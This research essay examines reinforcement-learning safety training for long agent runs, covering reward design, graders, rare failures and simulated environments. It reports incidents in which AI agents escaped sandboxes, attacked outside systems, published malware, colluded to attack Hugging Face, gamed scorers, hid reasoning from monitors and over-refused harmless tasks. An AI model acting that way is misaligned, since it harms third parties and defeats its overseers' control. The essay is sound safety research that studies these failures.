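| MOSAIC | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Phi-4 | Reinforcement learning | At most 20 turns |
| RUBAS | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, GLM-4.7-Flash | Reinforcement learning | At most 4 turns of 1,024 tokens |
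| AgentDoG 1.5 | Qwen3.5-4B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning examples of up to 16,384 tokens |
| SCOPE | Qwen3.5-9B | Fine-tuning | 15.07 steps on average, across safety and capability runs |

These safety episodes are much shorter than the capability training episodes in large developers' recipes, which can now run up to a million tokens. They can teach a model to distrust a web page it has just read or to ask before deleting a file, but they give it little practice at following an instruction it read hundreds of steps earlier.

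SCOPE limits depth further by splitting each run into one training example per step. Each example includes the recent interaction and a compact list of earlier actions, but not older screenshots. During reinforcement learning, SCOPE also divides a run's credit equally among its steps. This keeps a 50-step run from counting more than a 5-step one, but it doesn't identify which step deserved the credit.

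*Safactory* saves the state of an environment at important moments, so testers can return to one of these points and try different actions without repeating the earlier steps. The platform uses this for safety testing, but it could also supply training episodes that start late in a long task. In the database example, 64 attempts could all begin just before step 280, in a working environment instead of a written history.

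### What small models can show about frontier systems

These experiments are most useful for learning how to design a reward, because a frontier model could exploit the same weaknesses in a formula or checklist. The size of the safety gains is much less likely to carry over to frontier models, because small models start with different faults. Even Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B responded quite differently to RUBAS.

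In a limited comparison with larger models, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 MOSAIC's safety instructions and refusal tool. GPT-4o's harm score on AgentHarm fell from 0.31 to 0.07, and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06. But GPT-4o also began refusing 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 24%, when neither had refused any before. A capable model may therefore get much of the benefit from better instructions, so a test of MOSAIC's training on such a model would have to show an improvement beyond that.

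Small models are also poorly suited to research on very long safety episodes. If a model can't complete a 300-step task, most of its runs will fail for ordinary reasons, and few will reach the safety-relevant decision. Training time is another obstacle for academic teams. Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs. The database session would require at least 37 times as many generated tokens per attempt, so if training time grew in proportion, the same number of attempts would take more than five days.

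## Failures observed in long agent runs

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported serious failures in agent runs that lasted hours or days, far longer than the runs of up to 20 turns in academic safety training. The longer runs clearly gave these models more opportunity to do harm. The evidence that models become less safe as a run goes on is weaker, because in most cases the trouble began when the model had no honest way to finish its task. OpenAI also found that its capability training had rewarded some of the same behaviour.

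### Three reasons longer runs might fail more often

The simplest explanation for failures in long runs is that each step carries the same small risk of an unsafe action, so a longer run has more chances to fail. The risk of forgetting instructions adds up in the same way.

Alternatively, the risk per step could rise during a run. The model might lose track of its instructions or find it harder to change a plan after starting on it.

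Another possibility is that impossible tasks cause both the long runs and the misconduct. An agent stops when it finishes a task, so the runs still going after hundreds of steps are mostly on tasks it can't do, where cheating is most tempting. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible, and an agent has a 1% chance per step of finishing any of the others. By step 300, 85% of the runs still active will be on impossible tasks. If agents misbehave only on impossible tasks, at a constant rate, the average rate across active runs will have nearly quadrupled, even though no individual run has become more dangerous.

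The training needed depends on which explanation is right. If the risk per step is constant, short episodes could lower it. If the risk rises late in a run, the model would need practice with a long history in its context. If impossible tasks are the main cause, training needs to include tasks, short or long, where the right choice is to stop.

### A model that kept trying

The first explanation fits the internal model that OpenAI described in its July post. The company had paused access to the model after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had missed. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour getting around its sandbox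 to do so. OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on that part of the task.

The earlier models therefore stayed contained partly because they were less persistent. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no escape by the new model either. The case doesn't show that the model was more likely to break a rule late in the hour than early on, and OpenAI doesn't give failure rates by run length.

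OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access. By then it had retrained the model and added its new monitor, so this record doesn't show how much safer the model itself had become.

### When the failures began

The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment consist of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In each run, a Claude model had to find a hidden flag in a simulated company's systems. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

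Anthropic names two faults. One is the biased reasoning described earlier, which here meant explaining away signs that the systems were real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task.

| Model | What happened to the assigned task | When the harmful course began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Whether the task had a legitimate solution is unclear | Committed to its plan at about action 67 of 1,881 | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed |
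| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Began attacking outside systems at about action 772 of 1,329 | Broke into an outside system, then stopped on recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag on the intended target | Found a real company with a similar name at about action 1,816 of 2,074, in the run Anthropic studied most closely | Downloaded user data and deleted a record |
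| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made the target unreachable | After it had tried to abort the task and failed | Took control of an outside system and read one person's personal information |

The harmful course of action began 4% of the way through the Mythos 5 run, 58% through the research model's run and 88% through the Opus 4.7 run, so safe behaviour did not fail at a common point. In the last three incidents, the model turned to outside systems after losing its target or failing to find the flag there. Mythos 5 chose its harmful course early but took until about action 1,400 to publish a package that outside systems installed, so the misconduct itself accounted for much of the run's length.

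Anthropic also looked for changes within the Mythos 5 run by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

The drop is weaker evidence than it appears that the model became less safe as the run continued, because the model's answers did not reliably predict its actions. In another test, Anthropic replayed the point at which the model committed to acting, this time with clearer evidence that the target was real. The model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

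The model's rate of acknowledging possible harm fell to almost zero after the first compaction of its earlier steps. It rose to about 40% after the second, then settled near 30%. The rise suggests that the model's own record of the run had been influencing its judgment, but the drop after the first compaction doesn't support this.

An experiment with reminders gives better evidence that context affects behaviour. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then replayed the run from points near harmful actions. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

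In these replays, the model still had the instruction in its context but gave it less weight after a few more actions of its own. This happened much faster than the forgetting OpenAI described over long rollouts. Training against this fault may therefore not require very long episodes, because developers could start an episode late, with a record of risky work, and score the next few actions. But all the replays began in runs where the model was already misbehaving, so they don't show whether a well-behaved model would drift the same way.

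Other replays show that the lack of an honest way to quit mattered. In these, Anthropic gave the research model permission to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to use such an exit, but the command didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

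This failure came very late in a long run, but Opus 4.7 could still follow a clear instruction. In replays of the run, it interacted with the real company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

Long runs can also give a model more chances to stop. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic cautions that the decisions may be correlated, in which case the model could continue indefinitely.

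### Unsolved tasks in the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident involved far more runs. In July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with enough budget to work for days. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were instances of an internal research model trained for persistence, and around 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

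The strongest pattern in the data is that agents mostly discussed unsolved tasks on the board. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever answered 198 of the 898 tasks correctly. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible but very hard. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw, which is more than the share that nobody has solved. Both figures could be right if some recorded solutions used another route, since OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag.

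OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board at higher reasoning effort, which gives a model more tokens to work with. This is better evidence about length than the duration of the runs, because OpenAI set the effort levels, while a hard task can make a run longer. It still doesn't show which of the first two explanations is right, because an agent with more tokens has more chances to misbehave and can also work longer before it does. Extra effort probably mattered most on the unsolved tasks, since an agent that succeeds can stop before using the extra tokens.

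Forgetting the rules doesn't explain the attack. The instructions told agents to use only the assigned flaw, and according to METR the agents discussed this limit extensively. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The exact wording of the instructions is harder to assess because OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, as the journalist Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

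The influence of other agents may have mattered more than the length of any single run. METR tracked 533 agents on the board around the start of the attack, and over 90% of them joined it. Participation had been about 20% before one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then rose to over 90% within hours. Agents that arrived during the attack joined quickly, without first working on the board for long. If a rising risk per step were the main cause, these newcomers should have taken longer to join.

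Some of the misconduct also made the runs longer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. They could have passed days earlier by submitting those flags, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would check their methods. Much of their later work, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how to fool that scorer.

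OpenAI later tested the models on ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. Their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some cases. A long attempt at a hard task therefore doesn't have to end in an attack, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the runs it compared were equally long.

### How investigators chose the cases

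None of these investigations can measure how the failure rate changes with run length, because they started from known failures or searched for them. METR worked with about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected because the agent had interacted with the main message board. Tens of thousands of agents had attempted the tasks, so probably no more than about 6% joined the board. The rest could serve as a comparison group. If many of them worked just as long on equally hard tasks without looking for a way out, run length and task difficulty would explain less than they seem to.

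METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that it was misleading. OpenAI removed some figures that outsiders would need to compare runs by length, including details of the agents' budgets.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. That search missed the fourth incident, so Anthropic widened it to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing seven runs by either total wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because most of the transcripts didn't combine open internet access with a blocked or confusing task.

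A developer could separate the three explanations by creating solvable and impossible versions of the same tasks and randomly assigning agents short or long budgets. If failures rose with budget on both versions, length would matter even when an honest solution existed. If they rose only on the impossible version, that would suggest that blocked tasks are the main problem and that length makes it worse. The developer could also compare early and late steps within each group to see whether the risk per step rises.

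### Capability training that rewarded unsafe behaviour

Some of the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack had appeared during training two months earlier. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to break into an internal service to get online, and failed. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it, and more agents began exchanging messages on this improvised message board. The research model behind most of the July attack trained while the board and a route to the internet were available.

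In other training tasks, agents earned rewards by breaking the rules. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got into the environment where the original was stored and copied the code. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no control for setting it, so the agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time.

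When OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning from past training, it found that cheating had risen over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, agents increasingly probed infrastructure they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says that rewarding the probing "can reinforce" it. The rise in probing is consistent with that explanation, but the model was also becoming more capable during training, which may have helped it find more opportunities.

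GRPO shows how one success of this kind could have a large effect. In its standard form, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r_i with the group's mean r̄, measured in standard deviations s:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

If 64 agents attempt an impossible task and one cheats, earning a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about 7.9. Each success on an ordinary task that half the agents solve gets an advantage of 1. If all 64 agents fail honestly, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, so its training may have reinforced cheating less strongly than this.

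Agents learn the unsafe lesson from the faulty reward, but longer capability episodes make that first successful cheat more likely because they give agents more time to find the fault. If each agent had a 0.01% chance per step of finding a cheat, the chance that at least one of 64 agents would find one would be about 17% in 30-step episodes and 85% in 300-step episodes.

Anthropic's data from training shows that such behaviour doesn't always increase. In some computer-use tasks, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, and models invented data, guessed passwords or reset other users' accounts. They sometimes justified this by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found this pattern in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Within the affected families of tasks, it fell from 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late. Whether unsafe behaviour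 increases seems to depend on what the graders reward, which may explain the difference between the two developers.

Neither developer has isolated the cause of its incidents, and METR's investigation did not cover training. According to the news site The Decoder, METR recommends ablation tests, which remove particular parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Removing the impossible tasks from one copy of a training run, and only the longest solvable tasks from another, would show whether faulty rewards or task length contributed more to the failures.

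## Grading long episodes and finding the step at fault

Human reading time no longer limits safety episodes, because a language-model grader can read a 300-step run much faster than a person can. Deciding whether the run was acceptable is still difficult. On the BLINDSPOT benchmark, fixed checks combined with a language-model judge matched 96% of the final labels, but those runs averaged only 14.7 turns.

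Even with a perfect grader, two problems would remain. Serious failures are so rare that most groups of attempts contain none, which leaves an algorithm like GRPO with no failures to compare against safe attempts. When a failure does occur, one score for the whole run doesn't show which step was at fault. Starting episodes late in a run, from a written history, eases both problems, and OpenAI already uses this format for testing. But a written history leaves out some of what makes long runs risky.

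### What a grader needs to see

BLINDSPOT contains more than 2,500 runs in which a simulated user either makes legitimate requests or tries to lead an agent into breaking a policy. Asif and colleagues sort the runs into five outcomes, including unsafe completion and over-refusal (turning down something the policy allows). Programs first replay each run and check what changed, such as whether a confidential file was shared. Language-model judges then answer narrow questions that the programs can't answer, and must cite the steps they rely on. People review the cases still in dispute.

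To see which evidence mattered, the researchers removed parts of this process and counted how often the rest reached the same label.

| Evidence used | Agreement with final label | Unsafe runs missed | Over-refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's final reply only | 71% | 22% | 18% |
| Language-model judge only | 86% | 11% | 9% |
| Fixed checks only | 89% | 7% | 14% |
| Fixed checks and judge | 96% | 3% | 4% |

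The final reply is a poor guide to whether an agent acted safely, because the agent can write a cautious message after sharing a file it should have protected. Fixed checks are better than judges at detecting harmful actions, but judges are better at deciding whether a refusal was justified. Long tasks built for safety can use both, while safety grading added to ordinary coding runs has to rely mostly on judges.

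These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because the final labels come from the same process. An error shared by a judge and the full process would count as agreement. Asif and colleagues also don't report agreement by run length, so the results can't show whether judges get worse as runs get longer.

ATBench, a test of graders described in *AgentDoG 1.5*, has 1,000 audited runs. A grader has to read each run in full because the unsafe step may come long before a harmless-looking reply. The Shanghai laboratory trained graders with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples, and reports performance comparable to GPT-5.4. Reading every run may therefore take fairly little compute. But the ATBench runs average 3,950 tokens, and the database session is about 150 times as long.

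ATBench also has almost equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, which makes a grader's flags look more reliable than they would be in training. Suppose a grader catches 97% of severe failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. On a balanced test, 99% of its flags would be correct. If only one run in 1,600 contained a severe failure, 160,000 runs would produce 97 correct flags and about 1,600 false ones. Training would penalise about 16 clean runs for every severe failure it penalised, and the model might learn to avoid whatever triggers false flags, such as mentioning a password in an honest report.

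Reading the model's reasoning can help a grader tell deliberate misconduct from a mistake. OpenAI found that actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour, but that deliberate underperformance can look like an honest error. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write less and escape detection. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every successful attack on the honeypots, so a safety grader should probably read both the reasoning and the actions.

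### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also behave well because it has learned what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that shares its developer's aims act the same way whenever the grader is right.

To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

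The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore changed the rate by 16 percentage points in the earlier version and 78 in the later one.

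Later versions may simply have absorbed the documents better. To test this explanation, the team invented preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. When users and developers disagreed with each other, the effect of the documents changed comparatively little. The trend therefore seems specific to graders, though it comes from a single training run, and safety training might have weakened it.

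Reward-seeking can undermine safety training of any length. Højmark and colleagues argue that penalising a reward-seeking model may only correct its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. In the database example, the model might learn to avoid deleting records because graders check for deletions, which would give it less reason to avoid deleting them where it thought nobody was checking. The model's stated reasoning won't always reveal this motive. In the team's targeted tests, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

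The motive may also appear only in some settings. Qi and colleagues trained a Claude model on hackable tasks, and it seemed aligned when no grader was in view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic could get the model to help with a terrorist plot or escape to the internet by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

More varied training may not fix this, and could make it worse, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every environment. If training covered 1,000 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind could earn reward in 0.1% of episodes, while reward-seeking could earn it in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of this effect, in which the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to dominate. The threshold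 is roughly a straight line when diversity and initial rarity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

That argument calls for some caution because honesty is also a general strategy, and more variety could strengthen it too if graders reliably rewarded it. Anthropic credits a broader set of alignment environments with reducing biased reasoning. Variety seems likely to favour whichever general habit earns reward most consistently, so OpenAI's plan to put alignment graders in every environment depends on those graders having few shared blind spots.

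A harmful habit can spread even if no grader rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

ΔT = Cov(w, T) / w̄

where T is the average level of a trait, w is how strongly selection favours each individual, and w̄ is the average of w. In reinforcement learning, attempts at a task take the place of individuals. The researchers trained a simple simulated policy with GRPO and left the trait out of the reward. The trait still became more common when it was correlated with good performance, and less common when the correlation was negative.

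In long capability episodes, an agent that continues despite warnings may finish more tasks than one that stops. Training would then make this behaviour more common, even though the grader checks only the finished work. A safety penalty has to be large and frequent enough to make continuing less rewarding than stopping, which is difficult when the worst behaviour almost never appears.

### Serious failures rarely appear in a group

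OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work shows how rare serious failures can be. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. If each attempt has a probability p of failing, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, gives 16 to 64 attempts as the group size for GRPO. If one attempt in 1,600 ends in a severe failure, only 1% of 16-attempt groups would contain one. In the other 99%, every attempt would get the same safety score, so the model would learn nothing from the safety part of the reward. The task part could still vary, and training would continue to improve the model's coding.

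The table shows the formula applied to several failure rates. The rate in the second row comes from Apollo Research, which tested whether Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research task and found 17 cases in 10,000 runs.

| Failure | Rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with a failure | Groups of 64 with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, severe flag in a coding task | 0.063% | 1% | 4% |
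| Astra, falsified data labels | 0.17% | 3% | 10% |
| Assumed 0.01% risk per step, over 300 steps | 3% | 38% | 85% |
| Astra, mild flag in a coding task | 13.6% | 90% | Over 99% |

GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so nearly every group of 16 attempts would have included both good and bad ones. The same training task would therefore have been far more informative for Sol than for Astra. As a model improves, its remaining failures become harder to train away with this method.

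The coding figures count how often a monitor flagged single turns, not confirmed failures. The risk over a full session might be higher because a session has many turns. Mild problems, such as overstating confidence, are common enough to provide plenty of training signal, but correcting them might not prevent severe ones.

When one attempt in a group of 16 fails severely, GRPO gives it an advantage of about −3.9, so the safety signal is an occasional large correction. A judge that ranks the attempts, as MOSAIC's does, can provide signals more often.

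BLINDSPOT suggests that some tasks are riskier than others, whereas the calculations above assume equal risk. When Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack repeatedly, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of the combinations on a single run and in 11% at least once over ten runs. If every combination had carried an independent 3% risk on each run, about 26% would have failed at least once, so the failures were evidently concentrated in certain situations.

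If all of Astra's severe failures came from 1% of coding tasks, about 6% of attempts at those tasks would fail severely, and about 65% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a severe failure. A developer that could identify such tasks, perhaps from its monitoring records, would learn much more from repeating them than from running more tasks at random.

Making episodes longer is less useful than the table might suggest. With a 0.01% risk of failure per step, a 30-step episode fails 0.3% of the time and a 300-step episode about 3% of the time. But the longer episode also uses ten times as many tokens, so at 500 generated tokens per step, both produce about one failure per 5 million tokens.

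The short episodes have a slight advantage here. A developer could run ten groups of 30-step attempts with the same number of steps as one group of 300-step attempts. On average, 0.47 of those ten groups would contain a failure, compared with 0.38 for the single long group, and each failure would be easier to locate. Longer episodes become worthwhile if the risk per step rises late in a run, or if the failure depends on a long history.

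Good behaviour can also be too rare to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this in simple games where a familiar tool, such as a key, usually works but the agent sometimes needs to switch to another. When successful switches were common enough in training, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the starting model and the best possible play on new problems. When they were rare, training strengthened the agent's preference for the familiar tool and left it performing worse than before training.

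The safety equivalent of switching is to stop and ask after the usual approach has failed. If nearly all coding tasks reward another attempt, a model may learn to keep trying in the few cases where it should stop. Anthropic's impossible tasks address this by rewarding only restraint. The games are far simpler than real agent work, but results from them suggest that such tasks need to make up more than a tiny share of training.

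### One score for hundreds of steps

In the database example, a single score for the whole run also penalises the 299 steps that may have been harmless. Over many failures, these misplaced penalties tend to cancel out, because ordinary steps also appear in successful runs. But this averaging requires many examples of the failure, so credit assignment is harder when the failure is rare.

The older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) tries to assign credit with a second network, the critic, that predicts the remaining reward at each point in a run. If the prediction falls sharply after an action, that action was probably a mistake. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, explain why this method becomes unreliable in long interactions. When the reward comes only at the end, little constrains the critic's predictions midway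 through the run, and its errors compound as they pass backwards through the steps.

They show this in a failed attempt to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching. After about 250 training updates, the critic's estimates began to vary wildly and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The updates to the model then became extremely large, and its success rate fell sharply.

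Part of the problem is that training reuses attempts from a slightly older version of the model, so it has to weight them by how likely the current model would be to produce the same text. PPO usually calculates this weight separately for each token. Li and colleagues calculate one weight for a whole turn of L tokens:

w_turn = ( π_new(turn) / π_old(turn) )^(1/L)

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the current and older models give to the turn. The exponent averages the effect over the turn's length, so one unusual token can't dominate. Together with a second method that dampens unreliable updates, this prevented the collapses they had seen with standard PPO and GRPO.

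More stable training is useful, but the method doesn't find the step at fault, because it leaves the original estimates of each token's advantage unchanged. For that, a developer could reward or penalise each step separately. The credit for the action at step t would then be

G_t = Σ γ^(k−t) r_k, summed over every step k from t onward

where r_k is the reward at step k. Suppose the only penalty is −1 for the deletion at step 280, and γ is 0.99. The deletion gets −1, and none of the later steps gets any blame. Step 40, where the agent came across the password and could have reported it, gets −0.09. But step 279 gets −0.99 even if the agent was only reading a harmless file. Step-level rewards protect the steps after a mistake, but they can still blame the wrong ones before it.

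They also require a much more accurate grader. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, about 95% of clean 300-step runs will receive at least one false penalty. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 6,000 steps. A program that counts database records could be that accurate, and SCOPE already uses programs to check for planted hazards after every desktop action. That rate would be much harder to reach with a language-model judge that assesses whether each step was suitably cautious.

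Frequent rewards also give the model more to exploit. An agent rewarded for every safety check might add hundreds of pointless ones, much as Claude Mythos Preview added excessive disclaimers to raise its honesty score. A safer design might limit step-level penalties to a few actions that programs can verify, and have a judge grade the whole run.

### What long attempts cost

Rare failures are expensive to find with full-length attempts. At Mechanize's prices, each attempt costs $7.50, so if one attempt in 1,600 contained a severe failure, finding one would cost about $12,000. A developer could avoid this cost by grading coding runs it had already paid for.

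Comparing attempts also requires them all to start from the same conditions, which live websites rarely allow. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that a thousand agents couldn't practise on Amazon's real checkout, because the company would detect and block them. Developers therefore have to pay for copies of such sites.

Because attempts take so much compute to generate, developers also have reason to get several updates out of each batch. According to Li and colleagues, hardware and memory limits make it necessary to split a batch into smaller pieces and train on them in sequence. The model changes as it trains, so by the last piece the attempts no longer represent its current behaviour. This mismatch is one source of the instability that Li and colleagues were trying to fix.

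### Starting just before the decision

Late-start episodes avoid much of this burden by starting the model in the situation that matters. OpenAI's two late-start tests of GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, suggest how much more often failures can appear this way. These tests are evaluations, so they don't show what training on such episodes would achieve.

In the first test, a second model called Auto-review has just blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In most of its failures, Sol retried similar commands rather than trying to exploit a weakness in Auto-review. In an updated version of the test, Sol failed in 7.3% of runs and Astra again in none.

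In the second test, Respecting Warnings, the barrier is part of the environment. The rates were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes, so the rates don't measure how often either model would cause serious harm.

If these rates held during training, a group of 16 attempts at the first test would contain a failure 56% of the time for Sol. For Astra, the first test would provide no training signal, but 97% of groups on the second would contain a failure. Ordinary coding tasks are far less informative because only 1% of groups contain a severe flag, although most of the late-start failures are much milder than those flagged as severe. Late-start tests also make credit assignment easier, because only a few new actions could have caused the result. A developer would need to write new scenarios for training, since training on the tests themselves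 would make them useless for measuring progress.

A transcript doesn't capture the full state of the environment, so the developer has to restore that separately. At step 280 of the database session, there may be half-finished changes, running programs and temporary files that the transcript doesn't mention. BLINDSPOT saves the environment at the point where a new branch begins. Asif and colleagues also compared their full environment with a text-only version, in which actions had no lasting effects. All 13 models behaved unsafely more often in the full environment, by 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol and up to 14 for Mistral Large 3. Starting an episode late from text alone could therefore miss some failures.

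The history also fixes the earlier steps, which this model might not have chosen. Developers can keep the situations closer to the model's real behaviour by taking histories from its own recent runs and replacing them as the model changes.

Stopping an episode too soon can also miss a failure, because a model may refuse once and give in later. In BLINDSPOT, Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually carried out the unsafe action in 47% of the runs where it had first refused, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated users kept pressing after a refusal, which wouldn't happen in most real tasks. Even so, a model gets no practice at maintaining a refusal if the episode rewards the first one and ends there. Scoring the next 10 or 20 steps would take more compute, but far less than running the whole session.

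Late starts can also teach a model to refuse whenever a history looks suspicious. To check for this, Asif and colleagues built "safe twins", which keep almost everything about a risky scenario but change the detail that made the action forbidden. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the unsafe action in 4% of attack runs, but it completed only 74% of the safe twins. In the database example, a twin could keep the first 279 steps almost unchanged and add the owner's permission to delete the old records. Training on both versions would reward the agent for noticing the permission rather than for always stopping at step 280.

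## Whether simulated environments are realistic enough

Simulated environments are realistic enough to test what a model does next in a real coding task. When OpenAI simulated the last turn of recorded tasks, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, and a perfect imitation would score 50%. Nobody has shown that a simulation stays convincing for the hundreds of steps a long safety episode would need.

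Realism matters because models may behave differently when they think a situation is fake. In Anthropic's re-creation of its cybersecurity incidents, models did severe harm only in runs where they treated some part of the situation as fake. Training in simulations could teach a model to behave well only when it suspects a test, or to treat harm as acceptable whenever the situation might be fake.

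### Why safety episodes need a simulated world

A safety episode has to let the model do the wrong thing, because reinforcement learning can only penalise what the model tries. In an ordinary coding task, most of the environment can be real. The agent works in a sealed container with real files and a real compiler, and the worst it can do is ruin its own copy. Safety tasks often involve things that can't be put in a container, such as another company's servers or a colleague who has to give permission.

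*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dilemma at OpenAI. Rebuilding everything an agent might interact with can be infeasible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the leaks and damage the test is meant to predict.

In the database example, the developer could run a real database program and fill it with invented customers, so deleting the records at step 280 would hurt nobody. But the agent would already have read logs, tickets and messages from the previous 279 steps, and any of them might look fake. Perhaps no customer has placed an order since the developer built the environment, or all the colleagues write in the same style.

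If each step had a 0.2% chance of revealing the simulation, a model would notice in about 6% of 30-step episodes and 45% of 300-step ones. A model that notices at step 20 also makes every later decision knowing that it is in a simulation.

### Language models as tools and users

The most flexible way to supply the missing parts is to have a second language model write them. When the agent issues a command, the surrounding software intercepts it and sends it to the second model with the history so far. That model writes what the real tool would probably have returned, and the agent receives this as the result. UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra worked this way.

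The second model has to stay consistent with what it has already generated. If the agent counts 412 old records at step 90, a query at step 280 should find the same 412 unless something has changed them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a grader that compares simulated tool responses with real ones, checking their format, their facts, and whether they refer correctly to data from earlier turns. For private or inaccessible data, the grader checks only that the response is valid and realistic.

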